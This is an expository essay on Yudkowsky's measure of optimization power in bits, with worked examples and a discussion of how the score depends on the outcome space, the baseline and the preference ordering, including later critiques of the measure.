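# Measuring optimization power in bits: how improbable an outcome at least as good would have been

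## What the measure says and what it needs

Optimization power measures how strongly a process pushes events toward outcomes it prefers. Its value in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the process's own preferences, as the one it brought about. A process that barely reaches the best quarter of possible outcomes scores 2 bits, and one that barely reaches the best thousandth scores about 10.

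Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the measure in two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* (13 September) and *Measuring Optimization Power* (27 October). He started from prediction to explain what he meant by "intelligence" in his other writing. Someone playing Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has little hope of predicting its moves but can much more easily predict that it will win. More generally, Yudkowsky argued, the more capable a mind is, and the better an observer knows what it wants, the more confidently the observer can expect an outcome that the mind ranks highly. The measure quantifies how high the actual outcome is in that ranking.

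His main illustration in September was a car. A Toyota Corolla contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and almost no arrangement of those atoms would be a vehicle. Most of the arrangements that run would serve a driver less well than the Corolla. A few would be faster or safer or burn less fuel, so the Corolla is not optimal, but it is heavily optimized, because its designers had to find one of the very few arrangements that work as a car. Any score in bits measures how small a share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the result, so a process can score very high even when much better outcomes are possible.

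In his September post, Yudkowsky gives the fraction itself as the measure and offers bits as an option. In his October post, he uses bits as the standard form and adds that the probabilities describe how likely each outcome would be "in the absence of optimization". People dispute what that phrase can mean when the optimizer is itself part of the world. In both posts, "improbability" refers to the small fraction, such as 1/1000, so a reader who takes it to mean the large number, 1000, will get the sign of the logarithm wrong.

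The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "optimization power" for a different quantity, the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* explains that he divides this effort by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving the system, to get the rate at which its intelligence changes.

### Orderings, probabilities and bits

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better, with ties allowed, but does not measure the gaps between them. A utility function measures those gaps by assigning a number to each outcome. If three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 10, the step from the middle outcome to the best is nine times as large as the step from the worst to the middle. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so 32, 34 and 52 would express the same utility function. Optimization power uses only the ordering,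 so changing the utilities from 0, 1 and 10 to 0, 1 and 2 would leave every score unchanged.

A "preference" here is an ordering of outcomes, and it doesn't require feelings or even a mind. In a later technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) counts natural selection as an optimizer because it produces strings of DNA that rank unusually high in fitness among all possible strings.

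The measure depends on a reference distribution, which gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes when the process under study is not optimizing. If all outcomes are equally likely, one can find the share at least as good as the one achieved by counting. Otherwise, one adds up the probabilities of those outcomes, or integrates for a continuous quantity such as a length or a price.

The base-two logarithm of a number is the exponent that turns 2 into that number. The base-two logarithm of 8 is 3 because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The result is measured in bits. One bit corresponds to one halving of the possibilities, or to the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Ten bits of optimization correspond to halving the set of outcomes ten times, discarding the worse half of what remains each time.

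For an outcome x, let F(x) be the tail fraction, the reference probability of all outcomes that rank at least as high as x, with x itself included. Then

OP(x) = log₂(1/F(x)).

Yudkowsky says an optimizer with 20 bits of power can hit a target that is one in a million. This is a close approximation, since one in a million is 19.93 bits and 20 bits is exactly one in 1,048,576. One in a trillion is 39.9 bits.

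The measure uses a logarithm because the raw fractions soon become unmanageable. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who kept shuffling a book's letters would need vastly more than a trillion shuffles to produce a play that matched Shakespeare's. For a case that is easy to calculate, suppose someone wants a pack of cards sorted by suit, ace to king, with the suits in a set order, and regards every other arrangement as worse. There are about 8 × 10⁶⁷ ways to order 52 cards, so if the reference distribution is a thorough shuffle, the sorted pack has a tail fraction of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷ and a score of 225.6 bits.

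### Eight outcomes worked through

For example, suppose the world has eight possible states, X0 to X7, all equally likely if the process does nothing, and the process prefers higher-numbered states.

| Outcome achieved | Outcomes at least as good | Tail fraction | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X7 (best) | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| X6 | 2 | 2/8 | 2 |
| X5 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| X4 | 4 | 4/8 | 1 |
| X3 | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
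| X2 | 6 | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| X1 | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| X0 (worst) | 8 | 8/8 | 0 |

With eight equally likely outcomes, the maximum score is three bits, because halving eight outcomes three times leaves only one. A more powerful optimizer in the same setting would also get X7 and score three bits.

The steps are unequal. Moving from X6 to X7 adds a whole bit, while moving from X0 to X1 adds about a fifth of a bit. This difference comes from counting states, not from how strongly the process prefers one state to the next. Zero is the score of the worst outcome, not the typical score of a random draw. A state drawn at random from the eight scores above zero seven times in eight, and scores one bit or more half the time.

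Ties lower the score. If the process is indifferent between X6 and X7, each has two outcomes at least as good as itself, and the best available score drops from 3 bits to 2. If it is indifferent among the top four, the best available score is 1 bit. A process with no preferences scores 0 whatever happens, which seems right. With the pack of cards, someone who wants each suit in sequence but does not mind the order of the suits will accept any of 24 arrangements, and the score falls by log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits, to 221.0. In chess, if an ordering distinguishes only wins, draws and losses, all the winning positions tie, and Deep Blue scores the same for a narrow win as for an easy one.

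The tail fraction includes the achieved outcome and any outcomes tied with it, as well as the better ones. This keeps the score finite as long as the achieved outcome had some chance of happening anyway. If only strictly better outcomes counted, X7 would have a tail fraction of zero and an infinite score, and so would the best outcome in any other finite list.

### The comparison with entropy

In the October post, Yudkowsky says that a calculation like this gives the entropy of something, and suggests calling it "negentropy of the system relative to a preference ordering". Negentropy is entropy with the sign reversed. Entropy, in bits, measures uncertainty about which state a thing is in, and equals log₂ N for N equally likely states.

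In the eight-state example, optimization power equals a reduction in uncertainty. Before anything happens, the uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If an observer learns only that the result was at least as good as X6, the candidates are X6 and X7, and the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit. The drop of 2 bits is the score of X6. In general, if k of N equally likely outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved, the drop is log₂ N − log₂ k = log₂(N/k), which is the formula for optimization power.

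A process can make the world more orderly for somebody's purposes without violating the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the total entropy of an isolated system cannot fall. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a thought experiment. A single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows whether it is set to 1 or 0. Someone forces it to 1, which saves the world. This removes one bit of uncertainty from the switch, and by the second law at least one bit must appear elsewhere, for instance in a photon of waste heat that flies off into space. A physicist would see no net gain in order, but someone who cares about the world and not about the photon would see a gain of one bit.

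The formula gives the same answer because it counts tied outcomes together. Suppose the switch and the photon each have two states, so that there are four combinations, each with a reference probability of one quarter. The photon's state doesn't affect the ranking, so the two combinations with the switch at 1 tie for best. Their total probability is one half, and the score is 1 bit. Removing the photon, or adding any number of others like it, leaves the score at 1 bit.

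Before the operation, the photon's state was known and the switch's was uncertain; afterwards, this was reversed. Someone who cared equally about both would have gained nothing. Yudkowsky concludes that optimization is possible because preferences divide the world into things that matter and things that don't, and disorder can be moved from the first to the second. Without this division, he argues, the second law would prevent people from optimizing anything. Entropy relative to a preference ordering can therefore easily decrease, unlike thermodynamic entropy.

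The analogy with entropy fails whenever the result is uncertain, because entropy describes a whole distribution and the score describes a single outcome.

### Three inputs, and how often anyone has them

A score in bits has no meaning until somebody specifies three things: the outcomes that count as possible, the reference distribution over them, and the preference ordering. Changing any of these can change the score, even if the process does exactly the same thing. The process above brought about X7 and scored 3 bits. It would score 1 bit if X7 had an even chance of happening anyway. It would score 4 bits if the list of possible outcomes included eight more, all worse than X0 and just as likely as the rest. If the observer reversed the preference ordering, it would score 0 bits.

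Yudkowsky's car example has the same looseness. He considers all the ways of arranging the Corolla's atoms, then all the running vehicles that one could build from them, then the possible ways of assembling its air conditioner. Each is a legitimate outcome space, but they lead to very different figures. If there were 4,096 ways to assemble the air conditioner and only one worked, getting it right would be worth 12 bits. If each of the 10²⁹ atoms could go in only two places, with all the combinations equally likely, the maximum score would be 10²⁹ bits. Saying that the Corolla embodies so many bits of optimization is therefore uninformative without specifying the outcome space. This matters to anyone who wants to use the figure, but it doesn't damage Yudkowsky's argument, which needs only the qualitative point that the target is tiny.

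The ordering of outcomes is the input Yudkowsky has continued to stress. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, uses the word "steering" for the older idea of pushing the future up a ranking. The book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, scores every predictor by the same logarithmic rule, but it treats the destination of steering as a free parameter and does not restate the measure in bits.

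Even with all three inputs, the calculation may be impossible, as Yudkowsky concedes in both 2008 posts. In September he writes that nobody can measure optimization exactly outside small, formal domains. In October he says the same of the vast majority of real-world problems and compares the measure to two other ideals that no one fully attains: revising one's probabilities over every conceivable hypothesis as evidence comes in, and always choosing the action with the highest expected utility. Both ideals are useful as standards for judging cruder methods, and he claims that optimization power is too.

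That defence seems fair, but it covers only the difficulty of calculating the measure, not the difficulty of defining its inputs. With a pack of cards, the inputs are known and the answer takes a minute to work out. With a well-specified engineering problem, the inputs may be clear but the count too large, and an estimate or a bound can then stand in for the exact value. With a Corolla, a scientific discovery or a war, there is usually no agreed list of outcomes and no agreed account of what would have happened without the optimizer, so it is unclear what one would be estimating. Yudkowsky came close to admitting this in his 2013 technical report. He kept hitting narrow targets as part of a definition of intelligence, but warned that the narrowness of the region a search reaches "does not correspond very directly to most historical observables". He thought it might be wiser to reason about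 observable quantities when asking how fast machine intelligence might grow.

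## Choosing the outcomes and the reference distribution

The choice of outcome space and reference distribution can give almost any process almost any score. Someone free to set the probabilities can assign a total probability of one millionth to the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, which gives a score of 19.9 bits, or 99%, which gives 0.01 bits. Giving every outcome equal probability removes that freedom, but the score still depends on which outcomes someone chooses to list. Some choices are much easier to defend than others, though which ones depends on what the score is for.

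### The size of the list

Suppose a machine must print a non-negative whole number, its goal is to make that number as small as possible, and it prints 0. If it has room for ten digits, 0 is the only one of 10¹⁰ possible outputs that is at least this good, so the score is 33.2 bits. If it has room for twenty digits, the score is 66.4 bits. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong, who used this example in 2012, pointed out that the solution is equally obvious in both cases. The extra digits only add worse numbers to the set of possible outputs.

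Adding better outcomes lowers the score. If the printer could also print negative numbers down to −10¹⁰, 0 would fall in the middle of the range and score about 1 bit.

A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, gives an extreme example of adding worse outcomes. If the list contains one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a vast number in which they break in various ways, anything that prefers the laws to hold gets a vast score for doing nothing. The commenter proposed weighting outcomes by how likely they were to happen anyway. The outcomes with broken laws then have a probability of about zero, so the score is also about zero.

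This kind of padding doesn't change the differences between scores. A printer that produces 7 has eight outputs at least as good as its own, so it scores 30.2 bits with ten digits and 63.4 with twenty. Both scores are 3 bits lower than those of the printer that produces 0. When two processes with the same preferences are compared on the same list, the number of terrible outcomes on the list therefore doesn't affect the comparison, but the number of excellent ones can.

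Sometimes a bigger space does reflect a bigger achievement. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) uses a measure closely related to optimization power. It compares the probability that a system reaches some set of rare but valid outcomes with the probability of that set under "passive dynamics", when the system doesn't intervene. The base-two logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second equals the optimization power if the system is certain to reach the set and the set contains exactly the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. One example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast gas molecules from slow ones. Converted to bits, the paper's estimates are about 31 for a demon working on 100 nitrogen molecules and about 7.6 × 10¹⁵ for one applying the same rule to a cubic millimetre of air. The second demon sorts far more molecules,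 whereas the twenty-digit printer does nothing extra for its additional 33 bits.

### Infinite lists and continuous quantities

Equal counting fails if the printer has no limit on digits. If every whole number gets the same positive probability, the total is infinite, and if every number gets zero, the total is zero, but probabilities must add up to 1. Taking the limit of longer and longer lists doesn't help. If the machine prefers small numbers, the scores for printing 0 and 1,000,000 both grow by 3.3 bits with each extra digit allowed, without limit. If it prefers large numbers, every number scores 0, however strongly the machine prefers some to others, because each has finitely many outputs below it and infinitely many above.

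Even a finite answer may depend on the order of the list. Suppose a machine succeeds if it outputs an even number. In the usual order (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on), half the outputs are acceptable in the long run, so success counts as 1 bit. If the list instead puts two odd numbers before each even one (1, 3, 0, 5, 7, 2 and so on), it still contains every whole number exactly once, but only a third of the outputs are acceptable in the long run, and success counts as 1.58 bits.

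Unlimited search spaces are common in practice. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of searching for the shortest program that does a given job. The candidates are all possible programs, and until the search succeeds, nobody knows how many it will have to cover.

With continuous quantities, the score depends on which variable is assumed to be uniformly distributed. Suppose a machine cuts square plates with sides of up to one metre, larger plates are better, and it has just cut one with a side of 0.99 metres. If all side lengths are equally likely, the tail fraction is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the score is 6.6 bits. If all areas are equally likely, the tail fraction is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 and the score is 5.7 bits, even though the plates and their ranking are the same. If the tenth power of the side were uniformly distributed, the score would be 3.4 bits, and with the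 hundredth power it would be 0.7 bits. Any positive score is possible with a suitable power.

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky said to "put a measure on the state space", meaning a rule that assigns sizes to sets of outcomes. The plates example shows how much depends on that choice. Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, reflects this in its terminology by speaking of bits of optimization only where the states already have a probability measure.

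The difficulty goes away if the probabilities come from facts about the machine. Suppose that, with its controller disconnected, it cuts a plate at least 0.99 metres wide one time in 64. The score is then 6 bits, whether the records list sides, areas or weights, because "at least as large as this one" refers to the same plates in each case. Changing the variable causes a problem only when outcomes are assumed to be equally likely.

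### The level of detail

The number of bits also depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. One example, from the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, is a robot that tidies a room. If the only outcomes are tidy and untidy, equal counting gives the robot 1 bit for a tidy room. If the outcomes are the possible arrangements of ten objects, each of which could be in any of eight places, and only one arrangement is tidy, equal counting gives 30 bits.

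The commenter instead used a belief about what would happen without the robot, and put the chance of a tidy room at 1 in 2,048, which gives 11 bits. The longer list gives the same result because the finer outcomes split the original probability between them and tie in the ranking, as the photon's states did in Yudkowsky's switch example.

Very fine descriptions are also risky, because small physical changes can be extremely improbable at the scale of molecules. Chattopadhyay estimates that the entropy of a gas has a probability of about 10⁻³¹⁴⁶ of falling by 10⁻¹⁹ joules per kelvin if nothing intervenes, or roughly 10,450 bits. A cup of tea loses some thirty quintillion times that much entropy when it cools by one degree. If a calculation counts arrangements of molecules as equally likely, heat flows can easily contribute far more bits than whatever anyone was trying to do. Chattopadhyay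 avoids unlimited detail by dividing a system's possible histories into cells at a stated resolution and computing probabilities only for whole cells.

### Matching worlds with and without the process

Armstrong also raised a problem that remains even when everyone agrees on the grain. Eight outcomes that are equally likely in the absence of a process are eight worlds that don't contain it. A complete description of a world includes whether the process exists there, so strictly speaking the outcome that the process brings about isn't any of the eight. Someone has to decide which world without the process corresponds to which world with it. Moreover, the process would have prevented most of the worlds that contain it.

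Armstrong suggested some form of coarse-graining, which means grouping together worlds that differ only in ways one has decided to ignore. For the tidying robot, the description records where the books and clothes are and omits the robot. One can usually tell from the preference ordering which differences to ignore. If the robot doesn't care whether it is in the room, a tidy room with the robot ties with a tidy room without it, and both belong among the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

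The score can become uninformative when a process has preferences about its own existence. If the robot prefers any world in which it exists to any world in which it doesn't, and cares about the room only second, then no world without the robot ranks as high as the one it achieves. The tail fraction is zero and the score is infinite, however badly the robot tidies. The same problem arises with a poet who wants to have written a great poem and wouldn't be satisfied with somebody else's. One solution is to leave that part of the preferences out of the ordering, but then the score measures success at something slightly different. Another is to keep the process in both worlds, by comparing the working robot with the same robot switched off.

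### What takes the process's place

In the October post, Yudkowsky describes the reference probabilities as those with "no optimization processes around". A wiki entry expressed the improbability as the number of random tries needed to find something as good, and Armstrong, in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), asked what exactly a random try was. People have since answered in several ways, each time by choosing a baseline, the situation that the reference distribution describes.

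*Equal counting* treats every outcome on the list as equally likely. It requires no theory of what causes what, and it is clearly right when a physical symmetry makes the outcomes equally likely, as with a well-shuffled pack of cards. Without such a symmetry, the score depends on how the list was drawn up.

Most people seem to have in mind *the world without the process*. In the summary that accompanied the 2012 rerun of *Measuring Optimization Power*, the measure is how improbable it is that the process's goals would be met if that process were absent, whereas Yudkowsky's own wording removes every optimizer. For example, there might be two cleaners, either of whom would tidy the room if the other did not. If we remove only the one who did the work, the room still ends up tidy, so her score is 0 bits. If we remove both, the score is 11 bits, using the robot's figures. Zero is the right score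 for the difference she made, and 11 is right for how much optimization the state of the room reflects.

*A default action* keeps the process in the world and supposes that it does nothing, or does something standard. MacDermott and colleagues allow both readings of their default distribution. This choice suits anything with an off switch and makes it easier to match worlds. A comment on their post supports it by arguing that a person who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 deserves a higher score than one who already had the million and left it alone. It works less well for a process that can't safely stop. A driver who does nothing at motorway speed will crash, so against that default nearly everyone who stays on the road gets a high score. Also, if the default is a single fixed action with certain consequences, the default chance of doing at least as well is either one or zero, so the score is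 either zero or infinite.

*A stand-in agent* takes the place of the process. It could be a random chooser, a typical person, or a weaker program. For systems that write text, Chattopadhyay lists several candidates, including a model based only on which short sequences of words tend to follow one another, a language model that ignores the prompt, and a less capable generator. The choice greatly affects the score. Suppose one in a billion random strings of letters is an acceptable answer, and one in four answers from a small language model is. A system that always gives an acceptable answer then scores 29.9 bits against the random strings and 2 bits against the small model.

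A stand-in is useful because it separates what the process contributes from what its surroundings contribute. A commenter on *Optimization* observed that with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet he might manage to build a motor vehicle, while on a desert island he could hope for a wooden bicycle at best. The vehicle and the bicycle are easier to compare if the stand-in gets the same resources as the commenter in each case. Yudkowsky replied that cases like this were one reason he spoke of optimization *processes*, since a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as the crew that builds it. But if the process is the whole economy, the workshop is part of the process, so the stand-in can't have it.

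The baseline therefore depends on where we draw the boundary between the process and its surroundings. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can measure a system's agency, its capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, without first making choices of this kind. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, where the stick could reasonably count as part of the person or part of the world. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical account for later. For a score in bits, the effect of moving the boundary is easy to calculate, as the example of the driver below shows.

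*A universal prior* weights outcomes by simplicity. In the best-known version, due to Ray Solomonoff, a computer runs random bits as a program, and the probability of an outcome is the chance that the computer prints a description of it. Each extra bit in a program halves its weight, so outcomes with short programs get most of the probability. A commenter on the October post suggested this as a way to standardize comparisons. It also works for infinite lists of outcomes. In a crude version that can be worked out by hand, the number 0 has a probability of 1/2, 1 and 2 have 1/8 each, the next four numbers have 1/32 each, and so on, so the probabilities add up to one. The printer that prefers small numbers and prints 0 now scores 1 bit, whether it has ten digits, twenty or no limit. A printer whose only acceptable outcome is 7,203,918,846 scores 65 bits for printing it. With ten digits, equal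 counting gives both machines 33.2 bits.

That is an improvement if you think printing 0 shouldn't count for much. But no program can calculate the full version of the prior exactly, and the choice of computer can shift every score by up to a fixed number of bits, which may be large. Simplicity also has no particular connection with what would have happened otherwise. For example, a tidy room takes few words to describe, but that doesn't make a messy room likely to become tidy on its own.

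### One drive, many scores

Besides Deep Blue, Yudkowsky's example of a process with unpredictable steps and a predictable result was a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Suppose the route has ten junctions with three ways to go at each, and one wrong turn means missing the flight. The driver takes all ten correctly. The only outcomes that matter to her are arriving and not arriving.

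| Baseline | Chance of arriving | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The car turns at random at every junction | 1 in 59,049 | 15.8 |
| A stand-in driver is right 90% of the time at each junction | 35% | 1.5 |
| There is no driver, and the passenger has an even chance of finding a taxi | 50% | 1 |
| A stand-in follows the driver's phone, and is right 98% of the time | 82% | 0.3 |
| The passenger's own forecast, knowing who is driving | 99% | 0.01 |
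| The car goes straight on at every junction, and the route has a bend | 0 | infinite |

Equal counting alone can produce two of these figures. It gives 15.8 bits if the outcomes are sequences of turns, and 1 bit, without reference to a taxi, if they are arriving and not arriving. With a universal prior, the score would depend on the shape of the route. A short program can describe ten left turns, so that route would score much less than ten turns with no pattern.

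The number of bits credited to the driver depends on whether the phone counts as part of her or part of the car. If it is part of her, removing her also removes the phone, and random turning is a possible baseline. If it is part of the car, almost any stand-in could have made the trip by following the phone, so her contribution is a fraction of a bit.

The stand-in who is right 90% of the time represents ordinary competence. In the October post, Yudkowsky uses a similar baseline to explain why people give so little credit for "obvious" solutions. When people can see an answer without effort, it seems likely to turn up, so a solution that is only as good doesn't seem improbable to them, even though a chimpanzee or a snail might never find it. They count only intelligence above a base level.

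For instance, suppose that wrong turns only waste time, so more correct turns are better, and that a simple navigation program gets seven out of ten right. A car turning at random does at least that well about one time in 51, so the program scores 5.7 bits against random turning. A competent driver does at least that well 98.7% of the time, so the program scores only 0.02 bits against ordinary competence. Yudkowsky thought this was one reason why people in 2008 could say that artificial intelligence had made no progress. They were comparing programs with a level of ability that the programs had not reached, and any improvement below that level, such as the one from random turning to seven out of ten, looks like zero.

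Either baseline can be right, depending on the question. Random turning suits someone asking how much of the result needs a driver to explain it, while ordinary competence suits someone deciding whether to hire this driver or another one.

### Forgetting the agent

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, objects in *Meaning and Agency* (2023) that the baseline for the airport case is artificial. The passenger doesn't know which way the car will turn at the next junction, but she expects to reach the airport whichever way it turns, because she believes the driver is heading there. If her actual beliefs are the reference distribution, the driver's optimization power is about 0 bits. To get 15.8 bits, she has to remove her belief in the driver's purpose but keep her ignorance of the turns and everything else she knows about the city.

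Demski accepts that people can often do this. He doubts that anyone could write down a general procedure for it, and suspects that any such procedure would need an "agency detector", since one has to identify the agent before forgetting it. The measure could then be used to check agents one has already located, but not to locate them. *Robust Constraint*, an unfinished essay on optimization, presents the same difficulty as a dilemma. If the system under study includes the agent, the probabilities already reflect everything the agent will do. If it excludes the agent, somebody has intervened on the model to remove the agent, and has to justify how.

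A commenter on Demski's post distinguished two situations. In the first, someone climbs a hill expecting a natural forest and finds a grid of suburban houses. Her expectations included no builders, so they can serve as the reference distribution without her having to forget anything. In the second, someone who wants to know how capable a friend is can imagine a typical person in the friend's place, which the commenter didn't find strange. Demski agreed that this often gives meaningful results but remained doubtful about a general mathematical version.

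The same commenter proposed a method that does not require removing the agent. One could average over every course the system might take and see how far above that average the actual course ranks. The agent's own behaviour is included in the average but hardly affects it. This avoids drawing a boundary around the agent but, as the commenter conceded, requires a measure over every possible course of events. The problems of equal counting therefore return on a much larger list.

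In 2023, Zachary Kenton and others published an automatic way of finding agents, but it would not meet Demski's demand because it would need a baseline choice of its own. It looks for agents in a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which, and its results depend on which variables the modeller has included. Kenton's group pointed this out themselves, and Abel and colleagues later noted it too.

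Demski's alternative uses an observer's honest beliefs and no deletion. Roughly, Alice sees Bob as an agent pursuing a goal if she would copy his choice after learning it, supposing she had the same goal. Demski calls this endorsement. The passenger endorses the driver's turns because, if she wanted to reach the airport and learned that the driver would go left, she would go left too. But endorsement is all-or-nothing. Demski hoped to rank agents by asking whose choice Alice would still follow after learning somebody else's, but a commenter found a case in which these comparisons don't form a consistent ranking.

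Another commenter asked about a chess player whom Alice can beat. She wouldn't copy his moves, so by this definition she apparently wouldn't see him as an agent. A similar question came up about children, who are plainly agents although adults do most things better. Demski suggested judging them from the viewpoint of an observer with less information or less time to think. This is sensible, but it requires deciding how limited that observer should be, much as using optimization power requires deciding how competent the stand-in should be.

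His objection seems decisive against using the measure to discover agents from scratch. It matters much less for someone scoring a particular driver, chess program or company, because that person has already decided what to treat as the agent.

### Is the score about the world or the observer?

In the 2023 comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker started a related argument by objecting that the more one knows about an agent's inner workings, the less optimized its results should appear. Someone who wrote a search algorithm and knew exactly where it would end up would not be surprised by its output, but it would be odd if that stopped the algorithm from counting as optimization.

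Alex Altair, who works on the mathematical theory of optimization, answered that the surprise is conditional. The measure is how surprised an observer would be to see the state so far up the ranking if no optimizer were at work. She can work this out even when she knows there is an optimizer, though the surprise disappears if she takes it into account. In the table above, Baker's objection applies to the passenger's own forecast, which gives 0.01 bits, and Altair's answer is that nobody should have used that forecast as the baseline.

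Baker still found it strange to define optimization in terms of somebody's expectations, and compared this to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts what one sees. Altair replied that a system is optimizing when its state moves up an ordering, and that the score measures how much of this is going on, just as length measures the size of an object without defining what an object is.

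Another participant thought that the comparison failed because, unlike an object's length, a probability depends on who holds it. Her example was a taco, which is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. If the calculation counts the same list of outcomes equally in both places, the taco gets the same score in both, despite the difference in difficulty. If it uses realistic probabilities, the desert taco scores higher. For example, if a person wandering aimlessly came by a taco one time in four in Berkeley and one time in 4,096 in the desert, the scores would be 2 bits and 12 bits. But all the information about how hard tacos are to get is then in the probabilities, and she thought that working those out was most of the problem the measure was supposed to solve. She saw a parallel in physics, where treating entropy as only a matter of what people don't know seems to imply that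 ice melts because people lose track of its state.

The tidying robot in the reply scores 11 bits because a tidy room is unlikely if nobody brings the robot in, even though the observer may be certain that the robot will tidy the room. Learning more can raise or lower the score. An observer who finds out that the occupant is away all week might lower the chance of a tidy room without the robot to 1 in 4,096, which raises the score to 12 bits. If she finds out that a cleaner visits on half of all days, the score drops to about 1 bit.

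The reply added that a controlled experiment can replace the imaginary worlds. An experimenter sets up a messy room and records what happens with the robot, then sets it up the same way and records what happens without it. This largely answers the objection. If rooms without the robot turn out tidy once in 2,048 runs, that frequency is a property of the rooms, and observers who disagree about it can check it by repeating the experiment.

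Whoever designs the experiment still has to choose what may vary between runs. If the room were identical atom for atom each time, and nothing were left to chance, it would end up the same way on every run without the robot, and the score would be either zero or infinite. A figure like 11 bits is possible only because some things vary between runs (the weather, the occupant's mood) while others stay fixed. Once the designer has chosen what may vary, the score is a matter of fact. In the taco example, the designer has to choose whether to drop people at random points in Berkeley or outside a taco shop.

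Altair has tried to find a measure less dependent on an observer by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of a state. He proposed that a system undergoes optimization when this length falls, and he described the mathematics as unfinished. As stated, the idea leaves out preferences, so a process aimed at a complicated state would seem to be doing the reverse of optimizing if it succeeded. Another commenter doubted that any such attempt could work, arguing that a measure with no explicit baseline will turn out to be equivalent to one with some particular baseline, which its users then mistake for objectivity. The printer and square plate examples support this argument, at least for equal counting, which looks neutral but gives different results when ten digits are added or when areas are used instead of sides.

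### What to state alongside a score

Anyone reporting a score needs to state the preference ordering, which outcomes counted and how finely they were distinguished. They also need to state what belonged to the optimizing process, what replaced it in the reference distribution, what stayed the same, and whether the probabilities came from counting, a model or observed frequencies.

An adequate report for the driver might read as follows. She scored 15.8 bits for reaching the airport, with arrival and non-arrival as the only outcomes. The process is the driver and her phone. The baseline is the same car on the same roads, choosing independently and with equal probability among three directions at each of ten junctions, where any mistake means failure. The probabilities come from this model, not from observed trips. It would help to add that she scored 1.5 bits against a local driver who is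 right 90% of the time at each junction, so that readers can see how much of the 15.8 bits any local driver would have earned.

An infinite score is a reason to recheck the baseline. Usually, either a default action was too rigid, or the description of the outcome included the process itself, so no outcome in a world without the process could match it.

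## Fixing the preference ordering, given or inferred

The remaining input is the preference ordering. The rules supply it in chess, and a design brief may supply it in engineering. In many other cases, an observer has to infer the ordering from the process's behaviour and then uses the same behaviour to score how well the process did.

A preference ordering has to meet two conditions before anyone can compute a score from it. For any two outcomes, either one is better or they tie. The ordering must also be transitive, meaning that if b is at least as good as a, and c is at least as good as b, then c is at least as good as a. Real preferences often fail to meet these conditions. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a short online essay, gives the same conditions for orderings in general, apart from the allowance for ties.

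### Cycles

Yudkowsky's example of a cycle comes from evolutionary biology. Allele A, one variant of a gene, can displace allele B in a population, B can displace C, and C can displace A. Suppose the three are equally likely without selection and the population now has A. If we count the alleles that are at least as good by direct comparison, we get A and C, so the tail fraction is 2/3 and the score is 0.58 bits. If we also count whatever beats C, we add B, so the tail fraction is 1 and the score is 0. "At least as good" therefore does not define a single set. Direct comparison also fails to track progress, because the population can go from A to C to B and back to A, improving at every step, while the score stays at 0.58 bits.

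One fix is to treat everything in a cycle as tied. If another 13 alleles lose to all three, and all 16 are equally likely, then reaching the cycle counts as log₂(16/3), or about 2.4 bits, and moving around it counts as zero. This fits Yudkowsky's view in *Optimization* that a system isn't optimizing while it goes around such a cycle, unless the intermediate states are themselves highly valued.

Some apparent cycles come from describing the outcomes too briefly. A commenter on the post imagined a prisoner whose jailer offers him food, water or a good book every few hours. His choices cycle because after eating, he would rather have the book. If the outcomes include what he has already had, the cycle disappears. Another commenter described a man who gives up life on the street for a job and security, then finds security dull and misses the street. The replies said he had mispredicted what security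 would be like, which is a mistake about outcomes and not a cycle in his ranking of them.

Time causes a similar problem. Suppose one robot has the room tidy at noon and messy by evening, and another does the reverse. An ordering of room states doesn't rank the two robots until someone chooses when to look. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* explains that nobody can average over the day, because an ordering contains no numbers to average, so one can only pick out a particular state, such as the best, the worst or the median. Judging by the best state favours a robot that gets the room perfect once, while judging by the worst favours one that never lets it get very bad.

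### Gaps

An ordering has a gap where the process neither prefers one outcome to another nor regards them as equally good. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of the others. These gaps can't be treated as ties, because mushroom would then tie with anchovy and anchovy with pepperoni, so mushroom would tie with pepperoni, which contradicts the person's preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

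If we leave the gaps in the preference ordering, outcomes that can't be compared with the achieved one aren't counted as at least as good, so the score rises. With the three toppings equally likely, pepperoni scores 1.58 bits and mushroom 0.58. Anchovy also scores 1.58, because no other topping ranks at least as high. In the extreme case, a process that can't compare any of eight equally likely outcomes scores 3 bits whichever one occurs, while a process that is indifferent among them scores 0, even though neither is steering toward anything.

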